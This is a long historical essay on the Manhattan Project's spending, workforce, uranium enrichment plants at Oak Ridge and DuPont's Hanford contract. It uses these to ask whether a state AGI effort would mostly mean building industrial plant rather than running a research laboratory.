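# The Manhattan Project as an industrial production effort, and what it implies for a state AGI project

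## Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The Manhattan Project was the United States government's secret program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The Army took it over from a civilian science office in 1942. The first bomb was tested in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, and two more were dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. By the end of that year the project had cost about $1.9 billion. About five sixths of the money went to two factory sites, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, where industrial firms under Army contract built and ran the plants that made the explosive material. About 4% went to the best-known part of the project, the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where physicists under J. Robert Oppenheimer designed the bombs.

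The project is also a common model for people who want a government to lead the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If spending on advanced AI is divided the same way as spending on the bomb, a state AGI effort, meaning a program that a government leads or mainly directs, would be largely construction and plant operation. The government would need builders, power suppliers and equipment makers at least as much as a new laboratory. The phrase "a Manhattan Project for AI" would then be misleading, because it tends to bring to mind a few hundred brilliant scientists in one secret place. If AI spending is divided differently, the bomb project is a poor guide to who would do the building. The comparison relies on the project's accounts, and the share of spending that went to factories depends on what one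 counts as a factory.

### Fissile material and compute

An atomic bomb needs uranium or plutonium of a kind that can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. In 1942 almost none of this fissile material existed in usable form. The uranium that works in a bomb is the isotope uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. Raising that share, called enrichment, is laborious because the isotopes of uranium are chemically almost identical and differ only slightly in weight. Plutonium, which chemists had only just discovered, has to be made in a nuclear reactor. Some of the reactor's uranium fuel turns into plutonium, which a chemical plant then separates from the rest.

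Nobody had enriched uranium or produced plutonium on an industrial scale, and the project's leaders could not tell in advance which would work. They paid for both, including three uranium enrichment methods at once. Even so, the plants did not produce enough material for the first bombs until the middle of 1945.

The reorganization that brought in the Army left the scientists' own committee, S-1, with a budget of about $30 million for university research and pilot plants only. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes scientists as playing a supporting role from then on in a construction enterprise run by the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps created a new unit for the work, the Manhattan Engineer District, named for its first headquarters on Broadway in New York. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942. The same source likens the district's daily business to that of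 a large construction company. It bought land, let contracts, hired people, put up housing and ordered materials.

The expensive input in AI is compute, the processing capacity that developers use to create and run models. It comes from very large numbers of specialized chips in data centers, which are buildings with industrial-scale power and cooling. A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the most capable general models. Its researchers first use compute for experiments and trial runs, which is called research compute. The company then uses compute for the training run, which produces a model from data, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer users or do work.

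A uranium enrichment plant can only enrich uranium, whereas the same chips can run experiments one week, train a model the next and serve customers after that. An accountant could roughly separate the Manhattan Project's spending on factories from its spending on the laboratory by the address on each invoice. The address is little help in classifying spending on a data center, which depends on the work the company runs there.

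### The accounts to the end of 1945

The usual breakdown of the bomb's cost comes from *The New World*, the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reproduced this breakdown for a study of the cost of American nuclear weapons. Hewlett was chief historian of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that inherited the project, and had access to classified files. According to The President and the Bomb, a website on nuclear history, readers should treat his volumes as a first draft because, by his own account, commission officials could modify them.

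| Site or item | Cost to end of 1945 ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, total | 1,188.4 | 62.9% |
| – K-25 (uranium enrichment by gaseous diffusion) | 512.2 | 27.1% |
| – Y-12 (uranium enrichment by electromagnets) | 477.6 | 25.3% |
| – Headquarters and central utilities | 156.0 | 8.3% |
| – Clinton Laboratories | 26.9 | 1.4% |
| – S-50 (uranium enrichment by thermal diffusion) | 15.7 | 0.8% |
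| Hanford | 390.1 | 20.6% |
| Special operating materials | 103.4 | 5.5% |
| Los Alamos | 74.1 | 3.9% |
| Research and development | 69.7 | 3.7% |
| Government overhead | 37.3 | 2.0% |
| Heavy water plants | 26.8 | 1.4% |
| Total | 1,889.6 | 100% |

The historian Alex Wellerstein explains some of the line items in a blog post on these figures, *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). "Special operating materials" were raw materials for the whole project, mostly uranium, with some highly refined graphite and fluorine. Heavy water was a backup in case graphite failed to slow neutrons in the Hanford reactors. Clinton Laboratories was a research site inside the Oak Ridge reservation, with a pilot reactor that made small amounts of plutonium.

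The production share, the part of spending that went to building and running plants, depends on which of these lines are counted. K-25, Y-12, S-50 and Hanford together make up 74%. Adding the utilities and headquarters at Oak Ridge, which existed mainly to keep the enrichment plants going, raises the share to 82%, close to Wellerstein's "some 80%". Including raw materials and heavy water as well brings it to 89%.

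Los Alamos alone accounts for 3.9% of the spending. Adding the general research and development line brings the research share to 7.6%, and adding Clinton Laboratories brings it to 9.0%. The familiar 4% is therefore the share of one laboratory, and all the research identified in the table cost more than twice as much. Even at 9.0%, production spending is at least eight times as large as research spending, so the general finding holds under either count. The choice of count would matter a good deal in a comparison with an industry that split its spending more evenly between research and production.

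The table also has two limits that regrouping its lines can't fix. Hewlett and Anderson sorted costs by place, not by kind of work, so the pay of an engineer who spent two years on an unsolved process problem under a plant contract is counted as a plant cost. Each line also combines the cost of building a facility with the cost of running it.

The official history partly solves that second problem by also splitting every line into "plant" and "operations". Plant comes to $1,382 million, or 73% of the total. The historians did not define either term, but Wellerstein guesses that plant means construction and other one-off costs, such as large purchases of materials, while operations means wages, electricity and other day-to-day costs. The individual lines mostly fit that reading. K-25 was 89% plant and Hanford 87%, while Y-12, which needed a very large operating force, was 63% and Los Alamos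 about half.

In the accounts, 91% of research and development spending appears as plant. This may be because the money went mostly on buildings and apparatus, or because the accountants treated research as a one-off cost of starting the factories. Either way, the 73% is not a measure of factory construction. A safer measure is plant spending on K-25, Y-12, S-50, Hanford and the Oak Ridge utilities, which comes to $1,210 million, or 64% of the project's total spending. Running those facilities took another 18%.

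The budget lines for the plants may include some research. Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025), a blog post, quotes what appears to be Groves's memoir on a plant whose builders borrowed silver from the Treasury for its electrical conductors, which points to Y-12. Through the end of 1946, the plant had cost $304 million to build and $204 million to operate, plus $20 million for research and $6 million for engineering. Research and engineering together were thus about 5% of the total. It is unclear whether Hewlett and Anderson counted that research under Y-12 or under the general research line. If they counted it under Y-12, and every other plant line included research and engineering at the same rate, the project's research share would rise from 9% to about 13%. That is a rough illustration from one plant, and a plant with a harder development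 problem could have needed more research.

According to the same passage, the planners badly underestimated the size of the factories. They first estimated that the plant would cost between $12 million and $17 million, and soon raised that to $35 million, though for a much smaller plant than the one built. In December 1942 the committee that oversaw the project told President Roosevelt that the whole effort would cost about $400 million. By the end of 1945 it had cost nearly five times that.

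Other totals differ mainly because they stop at different dates. Atomic Archive gives about $2.2 billion "by the end of the war", but this matches the official history's figure for the end of 1946. The historian Stan Norris posted the official history's monthly spending figures in a comment on another of Wellerstein's articles. Spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944, and 1944 accounts for about half of the total through the end of 1945. The monthly figures add up to $1,910 million by then, about 1% more than the table by site, which is too small a difference to affect any of the shares.

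Brookings also leaves out the Army Air Forces' program to modify B-29 bombers and train their crews. The program cost $76 million in 1996 prices, against about $20 billion for the Manhattan Project up to August 1945, so this omission barely changes the total either. By comparison, Brookings estimates that the United States spent $31.5 billion in the same prices on all its bombs, mines and grenades during the war, and $64 billion on all its tanks.

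### The people on the payroll

Headcounts follow much the same pattern as spending, but the number writers usually quote is a peak, and many more people than that worked on the project in total. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, draws on the formerly secret personnel volume of the Army's own history of the project. The volume's monthly counts of contractors' employees are shown below for selected months.

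| Month | Construction | Operations and research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1944 | 84,547 | 40,763 | 125,310 |
| November 1944 | 51,937 | 59,289 | 111,226 |
| April 1945 | 36,357 | 68,469 | 104,826 |
| December 1945 | 8,153 | 46,564 | 54,717 |
| December 1946 | 3,003 | 38,057 | 41,060 |

In August 1942, the Manhattan Project was little more than a plan on paper. Its workforce peaked 22 months later, in June 1944, when two thirds of its workers were in construction. Operators and researchers did not outnumber construction workers until that November.

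The Manhattan District history records that construction employment peaked at 46,600 workers at Oak Ridge in April 1944 and 43,800 at Hanford that June. In its peak month, each site had slightly more than half of the project's construction workers. The operating workforce was far larger at Oak Ridge than at Hanford. Tennessee Eastman, which ran Y-12, alone reached 22,500 employees in August 1945. Wellerstein reads the Army's chart as showing a couple of thousand people at most at Los Alamos, under 2% of the peak total. The chart somewhat understates the laboratory's size because it covers contractors' employees, and the Army counted its soldiers separately. The town of Los Alamos, including families, reached about 6,000 people, while Oak Ridge grew to about 75,000.

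The Army's tables have the same weakness as the cost table, since they put operators and researchers in one column. They don't show how many of the 68,469 people in April 1945 were scientists, but given the size of the plants, most must have had other jobs.

The contractors hired about 610,000 people over the life of the project, a figure Wellerstein read off a graph, and more than 560,000 had left by December 1946. Many left because they had finished the job they came for, but turnover was also high during construction, averaging 20% a month at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge. At Hanford, three workers quit for every one the contractors dismissed. The most common reasons for quitting were illness and wanting to move elsewhere, and few people complained about the pay.

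Wellerstein estimated that it took roughly 485,000 people to make the wartime bombs. He assumed a replacement rate of about 17% a month for the whole project and subtracted everyone hired after August 1945. The true number may be lower, because a person who left one site and signed on at another would count twice. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* gives "well over 600,000", which is close to the count of hires up to the end of 1946. These totals help show how hard it was to keep the sites staffed, but the peak of 125,310 is a better measure of how big an organization the state needed at any one time.

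Very few of these people worked directly for the Army. The district hired companies and universities, which hired the workers. For construction and plant operation, it mostly used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, under which the government repays a firm's costs and adds a fee set in advance. Universities and other research contractors got their costs plus an allowance for overhead. Scientists, professionals and supervisors also came through these contracts, or their employers released them to join the project.

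The companies supplied the managers and methods, and the government provided money and used powers that no company had to give the project priority in hiring. The Manhattan District was the first organization to use a wartime system in which the federal employment service sent applicants to one particular employer before offering them any other job. When machinists and toolmakers ran short, federal officials made other war industries release them, over their employers' protests.

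### How the physicists came to stand for the project

Although much of the money and labor went into plants, the public story of the bomb centered on the laboratory, partly because of what the government chose to publish. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the officials who directed American war research, were corresponding about a public account of the bomb in March 1944 (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2017). Early in 1945, Bush asked Henry DeWolf Smyth, the chair of physics at Princeton, to write one. The government released the Smyth Report within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima, and Princeton University Press published it as a book in September. The first 60,000 copies sold out on the day of publication, according to *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (Graham, 2025).

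Smyth wrote mostly about physics because describing it gave little away. Physicists around the world already understood chain reactions and the basic ideas behind enrichment and reactors. The chemistry, the metallurgy and the detailed engineering of the plants were harder for another country to work out, and the authorities kept these secret. The press also focused on physics. Bunk's *Why the Fascination with Oppenheimer?* points to William Laurence of *The New York Times*, the reporter who witnessed the July test and whose articles dwelt on Oppenheimer and other physicists.

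Historians and scientists disagree about how deliberate the distortion was. Graham calls the report a misinformation campaign, designed to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, replied in a letter to the same magazine that the report was accurate and was meant to show journalists and former project workers what had to stay secret. These positions are partly compatible, because an accurate report can still mislead readers about the relative importance of physics and industrial engineering if its author is allowed to describe only the physics.

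Anker (2025), in *General Groves invented the Atomic Bomb, not Oppenheimer*, goes much further. He argues that officials promoted Oppenheimer as state propaganda and that the credit belongs to Groves. As evidence of rank, he notes that Oppenheimer earned $10,000 a year while Roger Williams, the chemist who supervised work by the chemical company DuPont, earned $26,400. This is weak evidence because the Manhattan District let each contractor follow its customary pay policies, so the gap may reflect differences between university and chemical-company salaries more than anyone's importance to the bomb. Anker's point that engineers and chemists outnumbered physicists in the project is better supported.

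Physicists initially believed they could do all the development and design themselves and leave engineers only to build the result, according to The Chemical Engineer's *History of Nuclear Engineering Part 2*. Oppenheimer publicly rejected that view in 1945, telling Congress that he deplored his colleagues' tendency to pretend they had done the job with their own hands. Without scientists there would have been no bomb, he said, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

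Wellerstein uses that testimony and the cost table to argue that the Manhattan Project was more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. On his reading, most of the money bought a system for producing weapons, and the three devices of 1945 were only its first output. His best supporting case is Germany. German physicists were wrong on some points and behind on others, but he judges that their understanding of the science was not very far off. Germany never came close to turning that understanding into an industrial program, and Wellerstein thinks this explains its failure far better than any gap in what Werner Heisenberg, its leading physicist, knew about chain reactions.

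The argument is persuasive about where the effort went and what a government had to organize. It is less conclusive about what could have made the project fail, because a cheap step can be as necessary as an expensive one. In 1944 scientists found that the simple gun-type design, which fires one piece of fissile material into another, would not work with plutonium. They turned to implosion, a far more complicated method, and were unsure enough of it to insist on a full test. If they had failed to make it work, the plutonium from Hanford, a site that had cost more than five times as much as Los Alamos, would have been useless for a wartime bomb.

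## Oak Ridge: the uranium enrichment plants

The gun-type design that failed for plutonium worked for uranium, and the scientists trusted it enough to use it at Hiroshima without a full test. The hard part of making the uranium bomb was getting enough uranium-235, which the three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge produced.

### Why enrichment took factories

The isotopes of uranium are so alike chemically that the plants had to separate them by weight. An atom of uranium-235 is a little over 1% lighter than an atom of uranium-238, which makes up nearly all natural uranium.

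Gaseous diffusion, the most expensive of the three methods, works because light gas molecules leak through a porous wall, or barrier, slightly faster than heavy ones. Uranium is a metal, so the plant first has to turn it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, in which each uranium atom carries six fluorine atoms. The added fluorine makes the light and heavy molecules even closer in relative weight, at 349 and 352 units. The leak rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the molecule's weight, so the lighter molecules get through faster by a factor of √(352/349), or about 1.0043. One pass therefore raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%. The gains compound, but it would still take about 160 perfect passes to double the ratio, which starts at roughly one to 140.

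Real equipment performed worse. Physicists at Columbia University built a pilot plant with twelve stages, each a single pass through its own equipment. The results suggested that producing highly enriched uranium would take about 4,600 stages.

Each stage also has to handle far more gas than the plant delivers, because most of the material is recycled many times. The Smyth Report, the government's 1945 account of the project, estimates that the volume of gas pushed through the first stage's barriers might have to be 100,000 times the volume that comes out at the top (Nuclear Weapon Archive, *Chapter X. The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*). Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory, describes thousands of miles of piping and hundreds of acres of barriers.

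The Smyth Report describes the separation theory as well understood by December 1941, a year before President Roosevelt approved the plant. This supports Wellerstein's argument that the project was mainly one of industrial production, though the report's description does not extend to the materials the plant would need.

### What the three plants did

K-25 was the gaseous diffusion plant. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant* describes 2,892 stages, each with a converter that held the barrier, pumps to circulate the gas, and heat exchangers to remove the heat from compression. Pipes carried the slightly enriched gas from each stage up to the next and sent the depleted gas back down, in an arrangement called a cascade. Once started, the process ran continuously. This was difficult because the gas corroded most of what it touched, and equipment that would have stretched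 about 20 miles end to end had to work with almost no leaks.

Y-12 separated the isotopes with magnets, using a method from Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. A machine called a calutron turned uranium into a beam of electrically charged atoms and sent it through a magnetic field inside a vacuum tank. The field bent the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two isotopes landed in different collectors. One calutron separated the isotopes far more fully than one diffusion stage, but it handled only tiny quantities, so the plant needed a great many calutrons.

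The engineers arranged the tanks and magnets in groups called racetracks, after the oval shape of the first ones. Alpha tracks did the first round of enrichment and Beta tracks the second. According to the Department of Energy's *Y-12 Beta-3 Racetracks*, an Alpha track held 96 tanks and a Beta track 36. With nine Alpha and eight Beta tracks, that makes 1,152 calutrons, which matches the total in Y-12 National Security Complex's *Buildings go up at Y-12*.

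A review committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer, nearly stopped the plant in late 1942. It recommended against a full electromagnetic plant because it thought a bomb might require 22,000 calutrons. The Y-12 National Security Complex calls this estimate a huge miscalculation. That criticism is a little unfair, since by 1945 the calutrons were working on uranium that other plants had already partly enriched. Even so, if the government had followed the committee's advice, it would not have had the plant that did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb.

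The last plant, S-50, used thermal diffusion, a method the Navy had been developing separately. Liquid uranium hexafluoride filled the narrow space between a hot pipe and a cooled one, and the lighter isotope tended to gather near the hot surface and rise. S-50 could enrich uranium only slightly and needed a great deal of steam. Groves ordered it in June 1944, when both larger plants were in trouble, and gave the contractor 90 days. The contractor could meet that deadline because it was copying a design the Navy had already tried and because K-25's power plant next door could supply the steam.

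The project's leaders had taken up these methods as alternatives in case some failed, but by 1945 they were using the plants in sequence. Early that year K-25 and S-50 both began to supply slightly enriched uranium to the Alpha tracks at Y-12. Later S-50's product went to K-25, K-25's went to Y-12, and the Beta tracks did the final step. A calutron could process only a limited amount of uranium a day, so feeding it more enriched uranium increased its output of uranium-235. Combining the plants let the project use K-25 before it could complete the enrichment alone, and S-50, which could never have done so.

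### The firms that built and ran them

| Plant | Design | Construction | Operation | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 | Kellex, with Columbia University | J. A. Jones | Union Carbide | Chrysler (converters); Allis-Chalmers (pumps and motors); Houdaille-Hershey, Linde Air Products and Bakelite (barrier material) |
| Y-12 | Stone & Webster, with the University of California | Stone & Webster | Tennessee Eastman | Allis-Chalmers (magnets); Westinghouse (tanks and related equipment); General Electric (power supplies) |
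| S-50 | H. K. Ferguson, from the Navy's pilot plant | H. K. Ferguson | Fercleve, a Ferguson subsidiary | Grinnell; Mehring & Hanson (columns) |

None of these companies had enriched uranium before, but they had experience in related work. M. W. Kellogg, which set up Kellex as a separate company for secrecy, designed plants for the oil and chemical industries. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman made chemicals. Chrysler made cars, and J. A. Jones was a general builder from North Carolina that hired more than 60 subcontractors for K-25.

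The Army accepted nearly all of the risk. Unusually, it did not require Kellogg to guarantee that the plant would work when they signed the contract in December 1942. The two sides put off the financial terms until April 1944, when the plant was well under way. Kellogg then received $2.5 million, about half of one percent of what K-25 cost. The Army probably could not have got a fixed price in 1942 for a factory whose central component did not exist. The presidential approval in December 1942 had assumed a construction cost of $100 million, about a fifth of the final figure.

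Some firms refused the work. Ingersoll Rand, which had started on the pumps for K-25, pulled out in early 1943. Two other pump makers told Kellex that nobody could build what it wanted. Allis-Chalmers then agreed to build a new factory for the pumps before their design was settled. The wartime government had full authority over money and materials, but it still had to persuade companies to take part, and the project depended on finding one that would.

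The suppliers also did some of the research. The converters had to resist corrosion, which nickel does, but making them of solid nickel would have used up the national supply. Columbia's laboratory tried to plate steel converters with nickel and failed. Carl Heussner, an electroplating specialist at Chrysler, found a way to do it with about a thousandth of the nickel that solid converters would have needed. Chrysler devoted a whole Detroit factory to the work and shipped more than 3,500 converters by the end of the war.

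The Army supervised all this with few people. Its office for K-25, in New York's Woolworth Building, began with about 20 staff and grew to a little over 70. Kellex had nearly 3,700 employees in 1944, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. *James C. Stowers's Interview*, from the same museum, describes the head of the office, an Army engineer, as a go-between for the military and civilian sides who worked closely with Kellex, Union Carbide and Houdaille-Hershey. The government's staff had to understand the engineering well enough to settle disputes and approve changes, but the contractors employed the people who did the engineering.

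### Buildings and operators

K-25's main plant consisted of 54 connected four-story buildings that formed a U almost half a mile long and more than 1,000 feet wide. The Department of Energy gives the buildings' area as almost 2 million square feet, but also says the structure covered some 60 acres, or about 2.6 million square feet, which matches the whole rectangle around the U, including the open ground in the middle. The plant had more than 5 million square feet of floor across all levels and was the largest building in the world when it was built. Workers moved almost 3 million cubic yards of earth to level the site.

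Y-12 was spread over more buildings. The Department of Energy's *Y-12 Electromagnetic Separation Plant* lists nine main process buildings and about 200 others, with nearly 80 acres of floor space. The smaller buildings included chemical works to prepare the uranium and recover the product, laboratories, shops, laundries and cafeterias.

The two plants differed much more in the labor they needed. K-25 employed about 12,000 people, just over half as many as Y-12. At its peak, Y-12 had about 19 operating staff for each calutron. K-25 ran continuously and relied on 130,000 instruments to control the flow of gas. Y-12's calutrons worked in batches, so crews had to load each one, keep its beam steady, then open the tank and recover the uranium that had collected inside.

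Tennessee Eastman had to build a workforce before it had a plant to run. Atomic Archive reports that the company hired and trained almost 5,000 operating and maintenance staff during the summer and fall of 1943, while manufacturers were still delivering switches, motors and tanks. Monthly turnover among Oak Ridge's operators averaged 6.6%, well under half the rate among its construction workers, according to the Nuclear Secrecy blog. A little over 40% of the operators who left had been dismissed, so the contractors were evidently willing to fire people they had trained.

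Some of the operating staff had scientific training. William Wilcox graduated in chemistry in 1943, and Tennessee Eastman hired him for a job it described only as secret. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*, he recalls that the site was full of construction when he arrived that October. He spent five years at Y-12 and 20 at K-25, where he became technical director for Union Carbide.

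The planners misjudged the size of the town as well as the cost of the plants. They first expected to house about 13,000 people. By the summer of 1943 they were planning for 40,000 to 45,000, according to Atomic Archive, which was still far below the eventual population.

### How much electricity Oak Ridge used

Many accounts say that Oak Ridge consumed one-seventh of the electricity in the United States. The claim goes back to Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer who ran the Manhattan District. Atomic Archive applies the figure to the end of the war, while the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*, the text of a sign at the site, quotes Nichols as applying it to the whole period from 1943 to 1945.

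The figure is wrong by a factor of about 16. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, compared Oak Ridge's wartime electricity consumption with national statistics. The site's consumption peaked in August 1945 at about 200 million kilowatt-hours for the month, an average demand of 269 megawatts. The country was generating about 22,700 million kilowatt-hours in an average month, so Oak Ridge's share was about 0.9%.

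Reed suspects that Nichols made the mistake because he was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplied the site. Oak Ridge's transmission facilities could deliver 310 megawatts, about one-eighth of the TVA's capacity of 2,507 megawatts at the time. This explanation is plausible but speculative.

Y-12 accounted for most of the demand. It used just over 1,600 million kilowatt-hours between November 1943 and July 1945, an average of about a third of one percent of national generation. Even by the corrected numbers, the demand was very large for an industrial customer. The choice of Tennessee also appears to have mattered, because the load was large for a single regional supplier, the TVA, whose capacity grew by about two thirds between November 1942 and August 1945.

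K-25 had its own power plant, the largest steam-electric plant built up to that time. Construction of the power plant began at the end of May 1943, more than three months before work started on the process buildings, because the generating equipment took a long time to obtain. The government could also sell the plant to the TVA if gaseous diffusion failed.

### Silver and priority ratings

Y-12's magnet windings needed thousands of tons of metal. Copper was the normal choice, but the rest of the war effort needed it, so the Army borrowed silver, which conducts electricity even better. According to the National Park Service's *Beta 3 at Y-12*, Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked the Treasury for 6,000 tons, and the project ended up with more than twice that. The National Park Service puts the total at 13,540 short tons (395 million troy ounces), while Atomic Archive puts it at "almost 15,000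 tons". Manufacturers turned the silver into strips for the magnet coils and into the heavy conductors that ran around the top of each racetrack.

The National Park Service values the silver at over $300 million in the dollars of the day, about as much as it cost to build Y-12. Because the silver was on loan, its value would not appear as spending in the project's accounts. A company building the same plant would have had to buy its conductors or compete for copper. The cost tables thus leave out part of the state's contribution, which was access to assets it already owned.

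Priority ratings were another contribution of this kind. During the war, the War Production Board controlled a rating system that required manufacturers with more orders than they could fill to take the highest-rated orders first. The project started with a rating of AA-3, too low to get scarce goods quickly. Two days after his appointment in September 1942, Groves asked the board's chairman, Donald Nelson, for the power to issue AAA, the top emergency rating. Nelson refused until Groves threatened to take the matter to the President. Groves promised to use AAA only when he had to, and the project's routine orders did not receive a rating of AA-1 until July 1944.

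A high priority rating moved an order to the front of the line, but the factory still had to be able to make the goods. According to Atomic Archive, Y-12 faced shortages of electronic tubes, generators and regulators throughout its construction. The project did best where it combined its priority with a technical substitute, such as silver for copper or nickel plating for solid nickel.

### Building K-25 without a barrier

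The barrier was the part of K-25 that separated the uranium isotopes. It needed vast numbers of extremely small holes, and it had to survive a corrosive gas for years without clogging or breaking. Factories also had to make it in enormous quantities to a uniform standard. When the Lewis committee recommended a full-scale plant in early December 1942, it knew that nobody had a material that met all these requirements, but it still judged diffusion to have the best overall chance of success.

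By March 1943 Kellex had a general layout, but it could not finish the design without knowing what the barrier and seals would be like, so work slowed. Edward Adler, a chemist, and Edward Norris, an interior decorator, had developed a promising nickel barrier at Columbia. Groves ordered it mass-produced at a new factory in Decatur, Illinois, that Houdaille-Hershey would run. At Oak Ridge, construction crews started on the process buildings in September and poured the first concrete in late October.

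In November 1943 Kellex combined the Norris-Adler design with other work to produce a better barrier, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Groves chose the new barrier in January 1944, and Houdaille-Hershey had to strip out machinery and refit the Decatur plant, which had been equipped for the earlier one. In the museum's *Percival Keith's Interview*, Keith, who headed Kellex, later described a separate change, from flat barriers to tubes, as instrumental in finishing the project.

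Construction continued in the meantime. Kellex had the first few stages ready for testing in April 1944, but the converters lacked acceptable barriers. K-25 was a third complete before a suitable barrier existed, and the problem did not look close to fully solved until late 1944. Union Carbide had taken on the job of operator in January 1943, but the plant did not begin producing until February 1945, when it started up section by section as crews finished it.

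Waiting for the barrier before starting to build K-25 would probably have been cheaper, since the project could have avoided refitting the Decatur plant. But K-25 took about 17 months from the first work on the process buildings to the first production, so at that pace a start in January 1944 would have put production in the middle of 1945. The government accepted the extra cost to gain time. It could build before the barrier was ready because most of K-25, including the foundations, the power supply and much of the piping, did not depend on which barrier was chosen.

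### The failure of Y-12's first magnets

Lawrence told a meeting in May 1942 that he foresaw no fundamental difficulties in building a large plant, though his laboratory had separated only millionths of a gram by then. The project skipped a pilot plant and went straight to full scale at Y-12. When crews tested the first Alpha track between October and mid-December 1943, tanks leaked and the magnets pulled them out of line. Welds failed, circuits broke down and the new operators made frequent mistakes.

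The magnet coils then shorted out because rust and sediment had got into their cooling oil. Groves inspected the track in December, shut it down, and had the coils sent back to Allis-Chalmers for cleaning and repair, according to Atomic Archive. The first Alpha calutrons ran in January 1944 on the second track, which also broke down repeatedly. These problems came from the difficulty of keeping oil clean and welds tight on a scale that the Berkeley laboratory had never had to attempt, not from the physics of the calutron, which was sound.

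Research also kept changing the plant during construction, and a single revised estimate could alter hundreds of machines. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned from Los Alamos that a bomb would need three times as much fissile material as previously estimated. Atomic Archive reports that Lawrence immediately pressed Groves to put several beam sources in each tank of the racetracks already being built.

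The cost table can include development work in a plant's budget line instead of counting it as research. The $20 million recorded as research on Y-12 probably leaves out the repair of the first track and the months engineers spent learning to run it, though both were development work in the ordinary sense. Much of what Kellex and Chrysler did for K-25 was also development work.

### The plants after 1945

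S-50 closed in September 1945, less than a year after it began producing. Y-12's electricity use dropped as soon as the war ended, and workers left in large numbers. K-25 had proved the most efficient of the three plants, and in 1946 it became able to produce highly enriched uranium without Y-12. By the end of that year, less than three years after the first calutron ran, the government had dismantled all nine of Y-12's Alpha tracks and six of its eight Beta tracks. The remaining two went on to make radioisotopes for medicine and research.

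K-25 lasted longer because the government still wanted enriched uranium, the only thing it could make. A second diffusion plant, K-27, started up beside it in January 1946, and three more followed in the early Cold War. K-25 stopped production in 1964, diffusion ended at the site in 1985, and demolition of the buildings was finished in 2017. Neither the cascades nor most of the calutrons were reused on anything near their original scale. The silver was still usable as metal, and the Treasury had the last of it back by 1970.

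## Hanford: how DuPont built the plutonium plant

General Groves wanted a single company to design, build and run the plutonium plant, whereas at K-25 each of those jobs went to a different company. He chose DuPont, an explosives and chemicals manufacturer in Wilmington, Delaware, and took about seven weeks to persuade it.

### How Groves persuaded DuPont

The Army's first choice had been Stone & Webster, the engineering firm that also had the Y-12 contract. Scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, the center of the project's plutonium research, rebelled against the choice in September 1942. According to *Supplying the Nuclear Arsenal* (Carlisle and Zenzen, 1996), most of them thought the firm's representatives were intellectually weak and too inexperienced. Groves, who took charge of the project that month, agreed that the firm lacked the experience.

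DuPont normally designed, built and ran its own plants, while most other American chemical companies subcontracted much of that work, as Johnston explains in *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible* (2011). It had also done a government job of similar scale. In the First World War it built a plant at Old Hickory, Tennessee, that could make 900,000 pounds of smokeless powder a day, along with a town for 30,000 workers, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*.

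The company joined in stages, at first without knowing the purpose of the work. In August and September 1942 it lent chemical engineers to the Chicago laboratory for a task the Army described only as militarily important. In early October it agreed to help design a pilot plant for separating plutonium, still without knowing how the plutonium would be made. The B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, a joint statement by the government, the university and DuPont, records this history. On October 31 Groves asked DuPont to take on the whole plutonium plant, including the reactors. He told its officials that no other company could do it and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer.

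DuPont sent a team to Chicago in November, before anyone had achieved a chain reaction. The team found grave difficulties but nothing that ruled the plan out. DuPont told Groves that regular production might begin in 1945 on favorable assumptions, but that the odds were poor. The company's experience was in chemistry, and it knew of no American industrial firm that had worked with nuclear physics. It was also short of technical staff, and it remembered the charges of profiteering that had followed World War I.

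DuPont suggested that the government compare plutonium with the other routes to a bomb before committing itself. This led to Warren Lewis's review committee, the same one that recommended K-25 and advised against a full Y-12. Three of its five members were DuPont employees. Atomic Archive describes their appointment as one of Groves's ways of enticing the company. DuPont was trying to avoid the contract at that point, so the appointments don't look like a conflict of interest.

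After the committee reported, DuPont repeated that it was reluctant, but the government insisted, and the company signed on December 21, 1942. Crawford Greenewalt, the chemical engineer who became technical director of the work, later said that the President's interest had made taking it on a patriotic duty, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The 1943 memorandum probably overstates the company's doubts somewhat, because DuPont wanted a record to justify its protection from liability. But Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), also writes that DuPont accepted only because the War Department and the President thought the work so important.

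### The terms of the contract

The December agreement was a letter contract, a short document that let work start before the two sides had settled the details. They signed the formal contract in the fall of 1943, about nine months after DuPont started work. It was a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract like those at Oak Ridge, but the fee was unusual.

The government repaid all of DuPont's costs. The company offered its estimates only as rough figures because it had made them before finishing the designs. The parties agreed that speed, certainty of production and safety came before cost.

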